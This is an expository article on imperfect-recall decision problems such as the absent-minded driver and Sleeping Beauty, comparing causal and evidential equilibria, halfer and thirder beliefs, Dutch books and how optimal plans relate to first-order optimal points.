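# Causal and evidential equilibria in games with imperfect recall, from the absent-minded driver to copied agents

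## Why does the absent-minded driver want to change his plan at the intersection?

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if she reaches a decision without information she once had. Most of game theory excludes such players. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, traces this exclusion mainly to a 1975 article by Reinhard Selten, who held that game theory deals with absolutely rational players and that such players never forget.

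Forgetful players are more common than this suggests. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated the two partners at a bridge table as a single forgetful player, because North cannot see South's cards. In 1957, the mathematician John Isbell was thinking of an organization whose members share one goal but cannot tell each other everything. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the example of an AI agent that runs in several copies, where one copy does not know what another has just learned.

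A player with imperfect recall may face the same decision more than once without knowing it, and two general theories of rational choice then differ on what she should do. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should judge an act only by what it causes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should judge it by how well she can expect things to go given that she performs it, which includes whatever the act indicates about things it does not cause. Each theory leads to its own notion of equilibrium, a plan from which the player has no reason to depart. Most work on these equilibria builds on the absent-minded driver, an example with one player and two motorway exits.

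### The plan in the bar

A man sits in a bar and plans his drive home. He must take the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. The intersections look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. The story comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

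Game theorists draw a problem of this kind as a tree. Play starts at the root, follows one branch from each node it reaches, and ends in a payoff. Some nodes may be chance nodes, where the branch is picked at random with fixed probabilities. The player chooses at the rest. An information set is a set of decision points that the player cannot tell apart during play, despite knowing the whole tree. The driver's tree has no chance nodes and a single information set, which contains both intersections.

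A player has perfect recall if, within each information set, she reaches every point through the same sequence of her earlier information sets and actions. The driver lacks perfect recall because his two intersections are in the same information set, but he reaches the first with no earlier decisions and the second after driving past the first.

A single journey can take the driver through the same information set twice, so he does not know which of the two choices he is making. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. A player can have imperfect recall without it. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a footballer chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks. By the second choice she has forgotten the first, but she always knows which of the two she is making.

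A strategy gives one instruction per information set, so "continue, then exit" is not a plan he can make. Without a random device he has two plans: always exit, worth 0, and always continue, worth 1. He does better with a behavioural strategy, which gives each information set a probability for each action, drawn afresh at every visit. Let p be the probability that he continues. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

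(1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p².

This is the plan's ex ante utility, its expected payoff before play begins. The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so his optimal plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Even if he decided by tossing a fair coin, he would get 1.25 on average.

### Why a coin helps him

A coin helps the driver if he tosses it again at each intersection, since only then can he continue at one and exit at the next. If he tosses it once, in the bar, and sticks to the result, his expected payoff is some average of 0 and 1, the payoffs of his two plans. This can't exceed 1, just as no lottery over plans can be worth more than the best of them.

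Isbell proved that players without absentmindedness never gain by randomizing, and Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof. If no path visits an information set twice, the probability of any path contains at most one factor from each set. The expected payoff is therefore linear in the probabilities at one set when those at the other sets are held fixed. A linear function has its maximum at a corner, so the player can replace her lottery at that set with the single best action and lose nothing. Repeating this at every information set gives her a pure plan, one without any lottery, that is at least as good as her original plan. The argument fails for the driver because the path to the motel uses the same probability twice, which puts a p² term in his expected payoff.

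Conversely, for any tree with absentmindedness, payoffs can be chosen so that randomizing beats every pure plan. Some path in the tree takes two different actions at one information set. No pure plan can follow that path, but any plan that gives every action a positive probability sometimes will, so randomizing is better if that path has a payoff of 1 and all others have 0. Tewolde and colleagues use an example of this sort, in which the driver faces three intersections and gets 6 for exiting at the third and 0 otherwise. All his pure plans yield 0, while continuing with probability 2/3 at each intersection yields 8/9 on average. Absentmindedness alone does not guarantee a gain, however. In the two-exit problem, randomizing helps only because home is worth more than twice as much as the motel.

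### The second thoughts on the road

When the driver follows his optimal plan and comes to an intersection, he has to judge which one it is. Piccione and Rubinstein base his beliefs on how often he would arrive at each intersection if he repeated the journey many times. Every journey reaches the first intersection and, on average, two in three reach the second, so three of every five arrivals are at the first. He therefore gives the first intersection probability 0.6.

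Write a for this probability. Let him choose a new p, for this intersection and for any later one, while a stays where it is. If he is at the first intersection, the whole journey lies ahead and the new p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, exiting takes him home and continuing takes him to the motel, which makes 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. He therefore maximizes

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p),

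and, for any a of at least 3/7, the best choice is p = (7a − 3)/6a. With a = 0.6 this gives p = 1/3. He had planned to continue two times in three, and now he would rather continue one time in three, because he may already have the dangerous exit behind him. By his present reckoning the change raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet if he had adopted p = 1/3 in the bar, the plan would have been worth only 1, no more than driving on to the motel.

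The formula gives the original 2/3 only if a = 1, that is, only if the driver is certain that he has not yet passed an intersection. Joseph Halpern, one of several theorists who replied to the puzzle, proposed a notion of consistency that has this effect, because the player reviews her plan only the first time she reaches an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in their answer to the replies, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, find this hard to understand. Perhaps a driver who wants to change his plan can infer that this is his first opportunity, since he would have changed it at any earlier one. But then he should also be able to draw inferences from not wanting to change it, and in that case he cannot rule out being at the second intersection.

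Exiting with probability 5/9 is the only plan that the driver would still endorse on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan time consistent if, at every information set that the player reaches under it, no other plan for the remainder has a higher expected payoff, given the beliefs that go with the original plan. If the driver continues with probability p, he visits the first intersection once per journey and the second p times on average, so a = 1/(1 + p). By the formula above, he would now prefer to continue with probability (4 − 3p)/6. The plan is time consistent if this equals p, which happens only at p = 4/9. That plan's ex ante utility is 32/27, about 1.19.

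| Planned probability of continuing | Ex ante utility | Belief that this is the first intersection | Probability of continuing he would now prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 (optimal) | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 (time consistent) | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

So the only optimal plan differs from the only time-consistent plan. For players with perfect recall, optimal and time-consistent plans always coincide.

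In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein restate the test using a program that computes the driver's rational strategy at each intersection. He can let it run, or replace it with another that continues with some stated probability from then on. It seems that somebody with a truly rational program should never want to replace it. But if the program continues with probability 2/3 and the alternative with probability 1/3, a driver who maximizes his expected payoff, and who thinks he would have left the program alone at any earlier intersection, switches. Only the strategy of exiting with probability 5/9 never gives him a reason to switch. Piccione and Rubinstein do not conclude that this strategy is the right one, and they add that one can easily devise other tests that it fails.

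### Neither new tastes nor news

The driver's wish to change his plan doesn't fit economists' usual explanations, which are that tastes change between planning and acting, as in Robert Strotz's work of the 1950s, or that the person learns something about how chance has moved. The driver wants the same things on the road as he did in the bar, and his problem has no chance nodes to learn about. He also knew for certain that he would come to an intersection.

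The optimal plan is still worth more to him at the intersection, 1.6, than it was in the bar, 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein report an argument by Adam Grove and Halpern that he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the journey before he starts, but would refuse it at the first exit he meets. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, attributes the shift to the information that circumstances have changed, although the driver expected this change. Rabinowicz thinks the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning his strategy.

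Piccione and Rubinstein find the conflict strongest when the driver cannot randomize. He then plans to continue, but at an intersection he gives each position probability 1/2, so exiting has an expected payoff of 2 and continuing has a payoff of 1. But if this reasoning is good, he would have followed it at the first intersection and left the road there. So he must be at the first intersection now, and he should continue. This circular reasoning arises from two principles that both seem sound: that an optimal plan need not be reconsidered unless information or preferences have changed, and that one should maximize expected payoff at every moment, given one's current beliefs.

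Time consistency is a demanding standard, as Piccione and Rubinstein stress, because it presumes that the driver can commit at one intersection to what he will do at the next. Battigalli illustrates this with an example that involves no absentmindedness. A player sees chance move left or right, with equal probability, and may then take a certain payoff of 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets what she saw and has to bet on it: a correct bet on left pays 5, a correct bet on right pays 6, and a wrong bet pays nothing. Her optimal plan is to take the 2 after left, and to go on after right and bet on right, which has an expected payoff of 4. If she sees left, going on and betting on left would bring her 5. But when she bets, she will remember only her plan, and under that plan she reaches the bet only after right. Battigalli asks how she could ensure now that she will bet on left.

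This is a strong objection to the test, and it also applies to the driver's problem. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the example contains no inconsistency, because the driver controls only his present choice.

### Gilboa's objection

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa attributes the paradox to the way the decision tree is drawn. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), he argues that decision problems can and should be formulated so that no information set contains two decision points on the same path. He derives this rule from the foundations of classical decision theory, where it is often only implicit. Piccione and Rubinstein had partly conceded the point in their closing remarks. In Leonard Savage's theory, the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does, but "being at the second intersection" depends on what the driver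 did at the first.

Many game theorists have worked within Gilboa's rule. Harold Kuhn, who introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953, excluded absentmindedness from his definition of a game, and so did Selten. *The Category of Node-and-Choice Forms* (2019) describes its absence as a standard property, widely regarded as very weak, and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) excludes it by assuming that players always know how many actions have gone before. In *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024), Emanuel Rapsch proves that no path visits an information set twice in his very general model of decisions, and calls this the Heraclitus property. He argues that absentmindedness is nonetheless coherent, and that the paradox comes from one way of modelling it.

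Others have kept using the model. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in a set of test problems for algorithms. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) applies it to economics, where Piccione and Rubinstein had said that imperfect recall would have to prove useful. With perfect recall, the paper's bargaining game has a unique solution, in which the players immediately agree on the proposer's terms. If the players are absentminded, there is another equilibrium in which the respondent would always reject those terms.

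Gilboa's own version of the problem replaces the driver with two agents who share his payoffs. Chance decides, with equal odds, which of them stands at the first intersection. Each acts at most once and does not know his position. If they continue with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff to both is

½ · p(4 − 3q) + ½ · q(4 − 3p) = 2p + 2q − 3pq.

The first agent is willing to randomize only if 2 − 3q = 0, which gives q = 2/3. By the same reasoning, p = 2/3. So in the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, they follow the driver's optimal plan, and neither wants to depart from it. In *More Absentmindedness* (1997), Barton Lipman judged this to be essentially Aumann, Hart and Perry's argument.

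Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded. They reply that treating the driver as separate agents rules out, by definition, a driver who controls what he does at a later intersection, so the conflict disappears because the model omits one side of it. They also doubt that any driver would see himself as two selves, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. And the two-agent game has equilibria that the single driver cannot imitate. In one of these, one agent always continues and the other always exits. They get home if the agent who continues acts first, and otherwise they land in the dangerous area. Their average payoff is 2, while no plan in the original problem yields more than 4/3.

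Gilboa can discard these lopsided equilibria by requiring both agents to use the same rule. That requirement comes from the original story, in which one man arrives at both intersections in the same state of mind. The two-agent tree itself doesn't impose it.

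## If the driver acts differently now, does he act differently at every intersection?

The driver is in the same state of mind at both intersections, so he can expect to decide the same way at each. Suppose he planned to continue with probability 2/3, and at an intersection he considers exiting for certain. If he follows CDT, he reasons that exiting here has no effect on what he did at an earlier intersection, so he assumes he used his planned lottery there. He assumes the same about any later intersection. If he follows EDT, he treats his choice as evidence of what he does whenever he is in this situation. Exiting now would mean that he exits at every visit, past and future, so he would have to be at the first intersection, about to turn into the dangerous area.

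Before he can put numbers on either line of thought, he needs beliefs about where he is.

### Counting visits or counting journeys

The two main rules for such beliefs take their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of all wakings follow heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because she knew that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin.

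Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, state both rules for any tree with one player. Let P(h) be the probability that play reaches the decision point h under the player's strategy. If she is at an information set I, thirder beliefs give each point h in I the probability

P(h) / (sum of P(h′) over all points h′ in I).

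The denominator is the average number of visits to I per play, which can exceed 1. For the driver, this rule gave the first intersection a probability of 1/(1 + p).

Halfer beliefs concern complete paths through the tree. Each path z that passes through I gets the probability

P(z) / P(I),

where P(I) is the probability that play reaches I at all. A path with two visits counts for no more than a path with one. To locate the player on her path, Piccione and Rubinstein's version divides the path's probability equally among its visits. For the driver, the journey that ends at the first exit has probability 1 − p, and the longer journeys have probability p, half of which goes to each intersection. He is therefore at the first intersection with probability 1 − p/2.

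Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules, under the names "consistency" and "Z-consistency", and had no firm view about which was right. Tewolde and colleagues call the second rule generalized double halving, after the double halfers in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Halfers agree that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, but disagree about what she should believe once she learns that it is Monday. Followers of David Lewis rule out Tuesday and raise their confidence in heads to 2/3. Double halfers stay at 1/2, because both outcomes of the coin lead to exactly one Monday waking.

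Philosophers still debate all of these positions. Zhang (2026) defends Lewis's position in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) imagines that Beauty dreams before she wakes, and uses principles that Lewis's followers accept to argue that waking should lower her confidence in heads below 1/2.

### The two equilibria

Tewolde and colleagues pair CDT with thirder beliefs and EDT with halfer beliefs. Under CDT, the value of an action a at information set I is the player's expected payoff from taking a at one point h in I and following her strategy everywhere else, averaged over the points h with thirder beliefs as the weights. Her strategy is a CDT equilibrium if, at every information set it reaches with positive probability, it uses only actions with the highest value. Checking individual actions is enough because the value of a lottery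 over actions is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

Under EDT, the player considers replacing her lottery at I with another at every visit to I. She values the new lottery by averaging the payoffs of all paths through I, weighted by the halfer beliefs that go with the changed strategy. The strategy is an EDT equilibrium if no such replacement has a higher value at any information set that the strategy reaches. The test must include mixed lotteries as well as single actions. For example, a driver who always continues would lose by switching to always exiting, but he would gain by switching to continuing with probability 2/3.

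Under both definitions, the player holds her choices at other information sets fixed. Without absentmindedness, the two rules give the same beliefs and the two definitions give the same equilibria.

### The driver and his twin

The causal equilibrium goes back to Piccione and Rubinstein's first paper. Economists often treat a person whose plans conflict over time as a series of selves, each in charge of one information set. A single self in charge of both intersections would expect to use any new rule again at the next one, and settle on exiting with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein instead assume that each visit has its own self, in what they call the modified multiself approach. When this self considers a deviation, it assumes that its "twin-self" will keep to the original strategy.

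Consider the optimal plan, p = 2/3, with thirder beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5. If the driver exits, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, an average of

3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5.

If he continues from the first intersection, his twin exits with probability 1/3, which pays 4, and otherwise drives on to the motel. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. On average this comes to

3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5.

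Since neither action is better, he has no reason to depart from his plan. For any other p, exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). He prefers to continue if p is below 2/3 and to exit if it is above, so 2/3 is the only CDT equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan is a CDT equilibrium in any one-player decision problem. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the approach to games with several players and proves that every finite game has such an equilibrium.

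Aumann, Hart and Perry, as reported by Piccione and Rubinstein, start from two observations: at an intersection, the driver can determine only what he does there, and he knows that the same reasoning holds at the other intersection. A decision is then right if it is the best one to take here, given that he takes the same decision at the other intersection. They consider this the only correct way to treat the problem. They accept that the driver weighs different things in the bar and on the road, but they deny that this is a paradox, because the plan that was best in the bar is still among the best choices on the road.

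Piccione and Rubinstein find these assumptions plausible but see no reason to treat them as the only possible ones. They ask why a driver should believe that changing his action now is a one-off event that gives no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. This is the intuition behind EDT.

Schwarz (2008) raises a different difficulty in *The Absentminded Driver*. If the driver is sure that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, every choice at this one has an expected payoff of 8/5, so he has no reason to pick 2/3 over any other probability. Since he would be just as indifferent at the other intersection, it is unclear how he can be sure of what he does there. The same difficulty arises for many equilibria in which players randomize, but not for an evidential driver with halfer beliefs, who strictly prefers 2/3.

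The two theories differ more sharply if the driver cannot randomize. A causal driver who plans always to continue prefers to exit once he is at an intersection. If he plans always to exit, he expects 0 from exiting and 4 from continuing. Either way he wants to do the opposite of what he planned, so there is no CDT equilibrium. An evidential driver compares always continuing with always exiting, and continues. Unlike Piccione and Rubinstein, Aumann and colleagues thought this version of the problem was not particularly interesting.

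### The time-consistency test

The test that selects exiting with probability 5/9 fits neither theory as defined here, because the driver changes his present and future choices but not his past ones. Under CDT, he would change only his present choice. Under EDT, he would change his past choices too, so if he now decides to exit more often, he should think it less likely that he has already driven past the first intersection.

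The test would suit a driver whose decision now causes his later decisions. Piccione and Rubinstein's replaceable program is an example, since a new program determines every later choice but doesn't affect choices already made. A causal driver who could replace his program would have good reason to evaluate the change as the test does. So the dispute about 5/9 is partly about how much the driver controls, and the story doesn't settle that.

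### Which beliefs go with which theory

The driver returns to his optimal plan only if he combines his decision theory with the right beliefs. The simplest case is EDT with halfer beliefs. Every journey passes at least one intersection, so arriving at one doesn't rule out any journey, and the driver still gives each journey the probability he gave it in the bar. He therefore maximizes 4p − 3p² again and chooses p = 2/3.

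Suppose he combines EDT with thirder beliefs. He is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + p), where p is worth 4p − 3p², and at the second with probability p/(1 + p), where it is worth 4 − 3p. Together this makes

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

At an intersection, the driver's expected payoff is twice his ex ante utility divided by the average number of visits. Its slope with respect to p, his probability of continuing, is zero when 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.528. Lowering p reduces the average number of visits, which makes his prospects look better on the road than they really are.

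If he combines CDT with halfer beliefs, he is at the second intersection with probability p/2, so exiting is worth 4 · p/2 = 2p. Continuing is worth

(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2 = 4 − 4.5p + 1.5p².

The two are equal when 1.5p² − 6.5p + 4 = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.743.

| Decision theory | Beliefs | Probability of continuing | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | thirder | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT | halfer | 2/3 | 1.333 |
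| EDT | thirder | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| CDT | halfer | 0.743 | 1.316 |

The last row assumes that a driver who believes he is at the first intersection trusts the stated odds of his lottery, but Schwarz's halfer does not. Supposing he is at the first intersection, he thinks the lottery is more likely to come out as "exit" than the stated odds imply, just as Lewis's followers become more confident of heads when they learn that it is Monday. For this driver, 0.743 is only a threshold. If he expects to continue less often than that, he wants to continue for certain, and if he expects to continue more often, he wants to exit for certain. At the threshold, he prefers either continuing for certain or exiting for certain to any lottery, so he never settles on a choice. Schwarz concluded in 2008 that the paradox disappears for halfers. His calculation shows this for EDT, but he left the causal case unresolved.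 Schwarz (2015) finds in *Lost memories and useless coins* that all four combinations lead to different solutions.

The first two pairs agree on 2/3 because, in any single-player game, an optimal plan is an equilibrium under both. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved this in a 2022 working paper, and Tewolde and colleagues give their own proofs.

### Betting on every waking

A problem like Beauty's illustrates Piccione and Rubinstein's argument against halfer beliefs. A fair chance move leads to either one visit or two, and at each visit somebody offers the player a bet that pays $1.10 if she is on the path with one visit and costs her $1 otherwise. With halfer beliefs, she values the bet at ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 1 = $0.05 and accepts. But on the longer path she accepts twice and loses $2, so her policy costs her $0.45 on average.

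This argument assumes that she follows CDT. If she follows EDT, she reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at both visits. She values acceptance at ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 2 = −$0.45, which is the value of the policy, so she refuses.

Thirder beliefs can also lead a causal agent to take a good bet that a causal halfer would refuse. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a passenger whose journey ends after one stop with probability 1/2. Otherwise he comes to a second stop, from which he has a 1/2 chance of reaching a place where each of his lottery tickets wins $100. He can buy a ticket for $30 at each stop. At the start, a ticket has a 1/4 chance of winning, so it is a bad buy. But if he buys at every stop, he gains $5 on average, because he buys more tickets on the journeys where they are more likely to win. A causal thirder believes a ticket wins with probability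 1/3 and buys it, while a causal halfer puts the probability at 1/4 and does not.

Other writers looked for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that loses 15 on heads and wins 15 on tails. At each waking, the bookmaker offers a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A causal halfer considers both bets fair, so she accepts them if a tiny bonus is added. She then loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, because on tails she makes the second bet twice.

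In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs devised a similar book against thirders who follow EDT. The Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and the bet at each waking loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. The total is again a loss of 5 either way. The table gives the value of accepting each waking bet rather than refusing it, excluding the bonuses.

| Bet at each waking | CDT, thirder | EDT, halfer | CDT, halfer | EDT, thirder |
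|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads +1.10, tails −1 | −0.30 | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.97 |
| Heads +10, tails −10 | −3.33 | −5 | 0 | −10 |
| Heads −20, tails +5 | −3.33 | −5 | −7.50 | 0 |

Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from every Dutch book of this kind. Conitzer (2015) explains the proof in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. Let C be Beauty's Sunday probability for an outcome, N the number of wakings that follow it, and X what the bet pays per waking if that outcome occurs. An evidential halfer multiplies the payoff by N, because she expects to make the same choice N times. A causal thirder counts the payoff once but multiplies the probability by N. Both accept exactly when the sum of C · N · X over all outcomes is positive. An evidential thirder multiplies by N twice, and a causal halfer doesn't multiply by N.

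A bookmaker can still beat a causal thirder if he knows more than she does. On Sunday he could sell her a fair bet on heads, and then offer her a bet on tails at her new odds of two to one, but only on Monday. Conitzer, following Hitchcock, doesn't count this as a sign of irrationality. If Beauty knew that the bookmaker offers the bet only on Monday, she would infer the day from the offer and refuse.

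Zhang takes the two Dutch books as evidence for halfer beliefs because he thinks EDT suits Beauty's situation better than CDT. He points out that on Monday her Tuesday decision is still in the future, whereas CDT normally holds fixed what has already happened. But a causal agent holds fixed whatever her act does not cause, whether it is past or future. The books don't favor either EDT with halfer beliefs or CDT with thirder beliefs, because an agent with either combination avoids both books.

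EDT does not protect Lewis's followers, either. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2008 that a bookmaker can tell Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the second bet. Suppose she has taken Hitchcock's Sunday bet. Her confidence in heads is now 2/3, so she considers it fair to win 10 on heads and lose 20 on tails. If she accepts, she again loses 5 overall. EDT doesn't help her, because she makes the second bet only once and has no repeated losses to count. Double halfers escape this book because their confidence stays at 1/2.

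Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a more general result in favour of the causal pair. In what he calls additive games, a causal thirder always maximizes her ex ante payout, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. He adds that this does not necessarily settle which beliefs are correct, since an agent's actions can look unreasonable for reasons unrelated to her beliefs.

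### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer drops this assumption and constructs a Dutch book against evidential agents, whether they are halfers or thirders. In this version, Beauty wakes on both days. One coin determines whether her Monday room is white or black, and a second determines whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

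Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a bet that wins 22 if the second coin comes up "grey" and loses 20 if it comes up "opposite". It is worth 1 on average, so she takes it. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet, which loses 24 on "grey" and wins 9 on "opposite". If she always accepts, she ends up with 22 − 24 = −2 on "grey" and −20 + 9 + 9 = −2 on "opposite".

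Suppose she wakes in a white room. There are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday and the second coin landed on "grey", it is Monday and the coin landed on "opposite", or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because each possible course of events contains exactly one white waking. The second coin therefore landed on "opposite" with probability 2/3. A causal agent values the bet at 2/3 · 9 − 1/3 · 24 = −2 and refuses. An evidential agent may reason that she faces the same problem in black rooms, so if she accepts here, she accepts there too. She then values accepting at 2/3 · 18 − 1/3 · 24 = 4. This value includes the bet's wins in black rooms but not its loss in a black room, because waking in a white room rules that case out.

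The book works only if her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, even though she can tell the two apart. If she treats it as evidence only about her choices in other white rooms, she values the bet at −2, as the causal agent does, and refuses. Tewolde and colleagues build this restriction into their EDT equilibrium, in which the player changes her behaviour at one information set and keeps it fixed at the others. Accepting in both rooms is therefore not an EDT equilibrium.

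Conitzer considers the restriction unreasonable as a general rule about evidence. If we see Kim treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Beauty might even know from a brain examination that the colour of a room has no influence on her decisions. The Dutch book still works if she is only 99 per cent confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms. An evidential agent who imposes the restriction avoids the loss, but only by ignoring evidence that she should use under her own theory.

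## How do the two equilibria compare with the optimal plan, and how hard is each to find?

For the driver with two exits, both kinds of equilibrium give the optimal plan. In other games, either kind can be much worse than the optimal plan, and some CDT equilibria are worse than every EDT equilibrium. These differences arise from how ex ante utility varies with the player's probabilities.

### The slope of ex ante utility

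The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Ex ante utility is the sum of each path's probability times its payoff, so it is a polynomial in the player's probabilities. If the two-exit driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e, his ex ante utility is 4ce + c². Conversely, Tewolde and colleagues turn any polynomial into a one-player game. A chance move picks one term of the polynomial. The player earns that term's coefficient, divided by the probability that the term is picked, only if she then chooses every action in the term. Finding an optimal plan is therefore as hard as maximizing a polynomial.

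Suppose the probability of one action rises by a tiny amount δ at every visit to an information set. A path that uses the action three times now has three slightly larger factors. Multiplying them out gives terms in δ, δ² and δ³, and only the first kind matters when δ is small. Each term in δ changes the action at just one visit. The slope of ex ante utility is therefore a sum over the decision points in the set: the probability of reaching each point, times the expected payoff of taking the action there and following the plan afterwards. Thirder beliefs are the same probabilities divided by the average number of visits, so

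slope for an action = average number of visits × CDT value of the action.

For the driver, the slope is 4e + 2c for continuing and 4c for exiting. At his optimal plan, c = 2/3, both slopes equal 8/3. He makes 5/3 visits per journey on average, and each action has a CDT value of 8/5. The product of these two numbers is the same 8/3.

So a small change at every visit, which is what an evidential agent considers, has the same first-order effect as all the single-visit changes added together. This estimate can be far off for large changes. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, every exit on a road is worth 1, and the driver always continues and gets 0. With ten exits, adding the slopes gives an estimated gain of 10 for switching completely to exiting, 1 for each intersection. But he can leave the road only once, so he gains 1.

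The probabilities at an information set must add up to 1, so the player can raise one only by lowering another. To first order, shifting a little probability from one action to another raises the expected payoff only if the second action has the higher slope. A strategy is a first-order optimal point, also called a KKT point after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, if at every information set it uses only actions with the highest slope. At any set the player reaches, the slopes are the CDT values multiplied by one positive number, so the actions with the highest slope are also those with the highest CDT value, and the condition is the same as for a CDT equilibrium. At a set she never reaches, all slopes are zero and the condition holds automatically. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues used this argument to prove that the CDT equilibria are exactly the first-order optimal points.

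An EDT equilibrium meets a stronger condition, since the player's lottery over actions at each information set is a global optimum for ex ante utility, given her choices elsewhere. Her choice at a set cannot affect whether she ever reaches it, because her first arrival precedes her first choice there. Computing halfer beliefs involves dividing by the probability of reaching the set, which is therefore a constant. Paths that miss the set add another constant to ex ante utility. So the lottery with the highest EDT value also has the highest ex ante utility. An EDT equilibrium resembles a Nash equilibrium in a team with one member per information set and a shared payoff.

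### Equilibria below the optimum

No change improves an optimal plan, including a change at a single information set, so every optimal plan is an EDT equilibrium. No change at a single information set improves an EDT equilibrium, so small changes there give no first-order gain, and every EDT equilibrium is therefore a CDT equilibrium. Every finite one-player game has an optimal plan, so it also has both kinds of equilibrium.

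Neither implication works in reverse. In the 2023 paper's main example, the player chooses between L, C and R at one information set and between X and Y at another. If she chooses L, she faces the first set again without knowing it. She earns 5 for L, then R, then X, and 1 for R at once followed by Y. Everything else pays 0. Writing each letter for its probability, her ex ante utility is

5 · L · R · X + R · Y.

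| Plan | Ex ante utility | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | yes | no | no |
| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| L or R with probability 1/2 each, then X | 5/4 | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose she plans on C and X. If she takes L once, she chooses C at her next visit and gets nothing. If she takes R once, she goes on to X and also gets nothing. No single deviation helps, but mixing L and R equally at every visit would bring her 5/4 on average. Even if she gives L and R a small probability of δ/2 each, she earns 5δ²/4 on average. This gain is of second order in δ, so it doesn't appear in the first derivatives.

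The plan of R and Y has a different weakness. R is her only best choice given Y, and Y is her only best choice given R. To reach the optimum, she would have to change her behaviour at both information sets together, and neither equilibrium concept allows for such a change.

The driver with three intersections, who earns 6 for exiting at the third, shows that a CDT equilibrium can be worth 0 even with a single information set. His ex ante utility is 6c²e, where c and e are his probabilities of continuing and exiting at each intersection, and his optimal plan gives him 8/9. If he always exits, he knows that any intersection he comes to is the first. Continuing just this once would take him to the second, where he would exit and get 0, because reaching the reward takes two deviations. Always exiting is therefore a CDT equilibrium. It is not an EDT equilibrium, since tossing a fair coin at every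 intersection would give him 6/8 = 3/4. For the driver with two exits, always exiting is not a CDT equilibrium either, because a single deviation takes him home.

Without absentmindedness, the CDT and EDT equilibria are the same, because the first-order estimate is exact. If the player has only one information set, the EDT equilibria are exactly the optimal plans, because the best strategy at that set is also the best overall plan.

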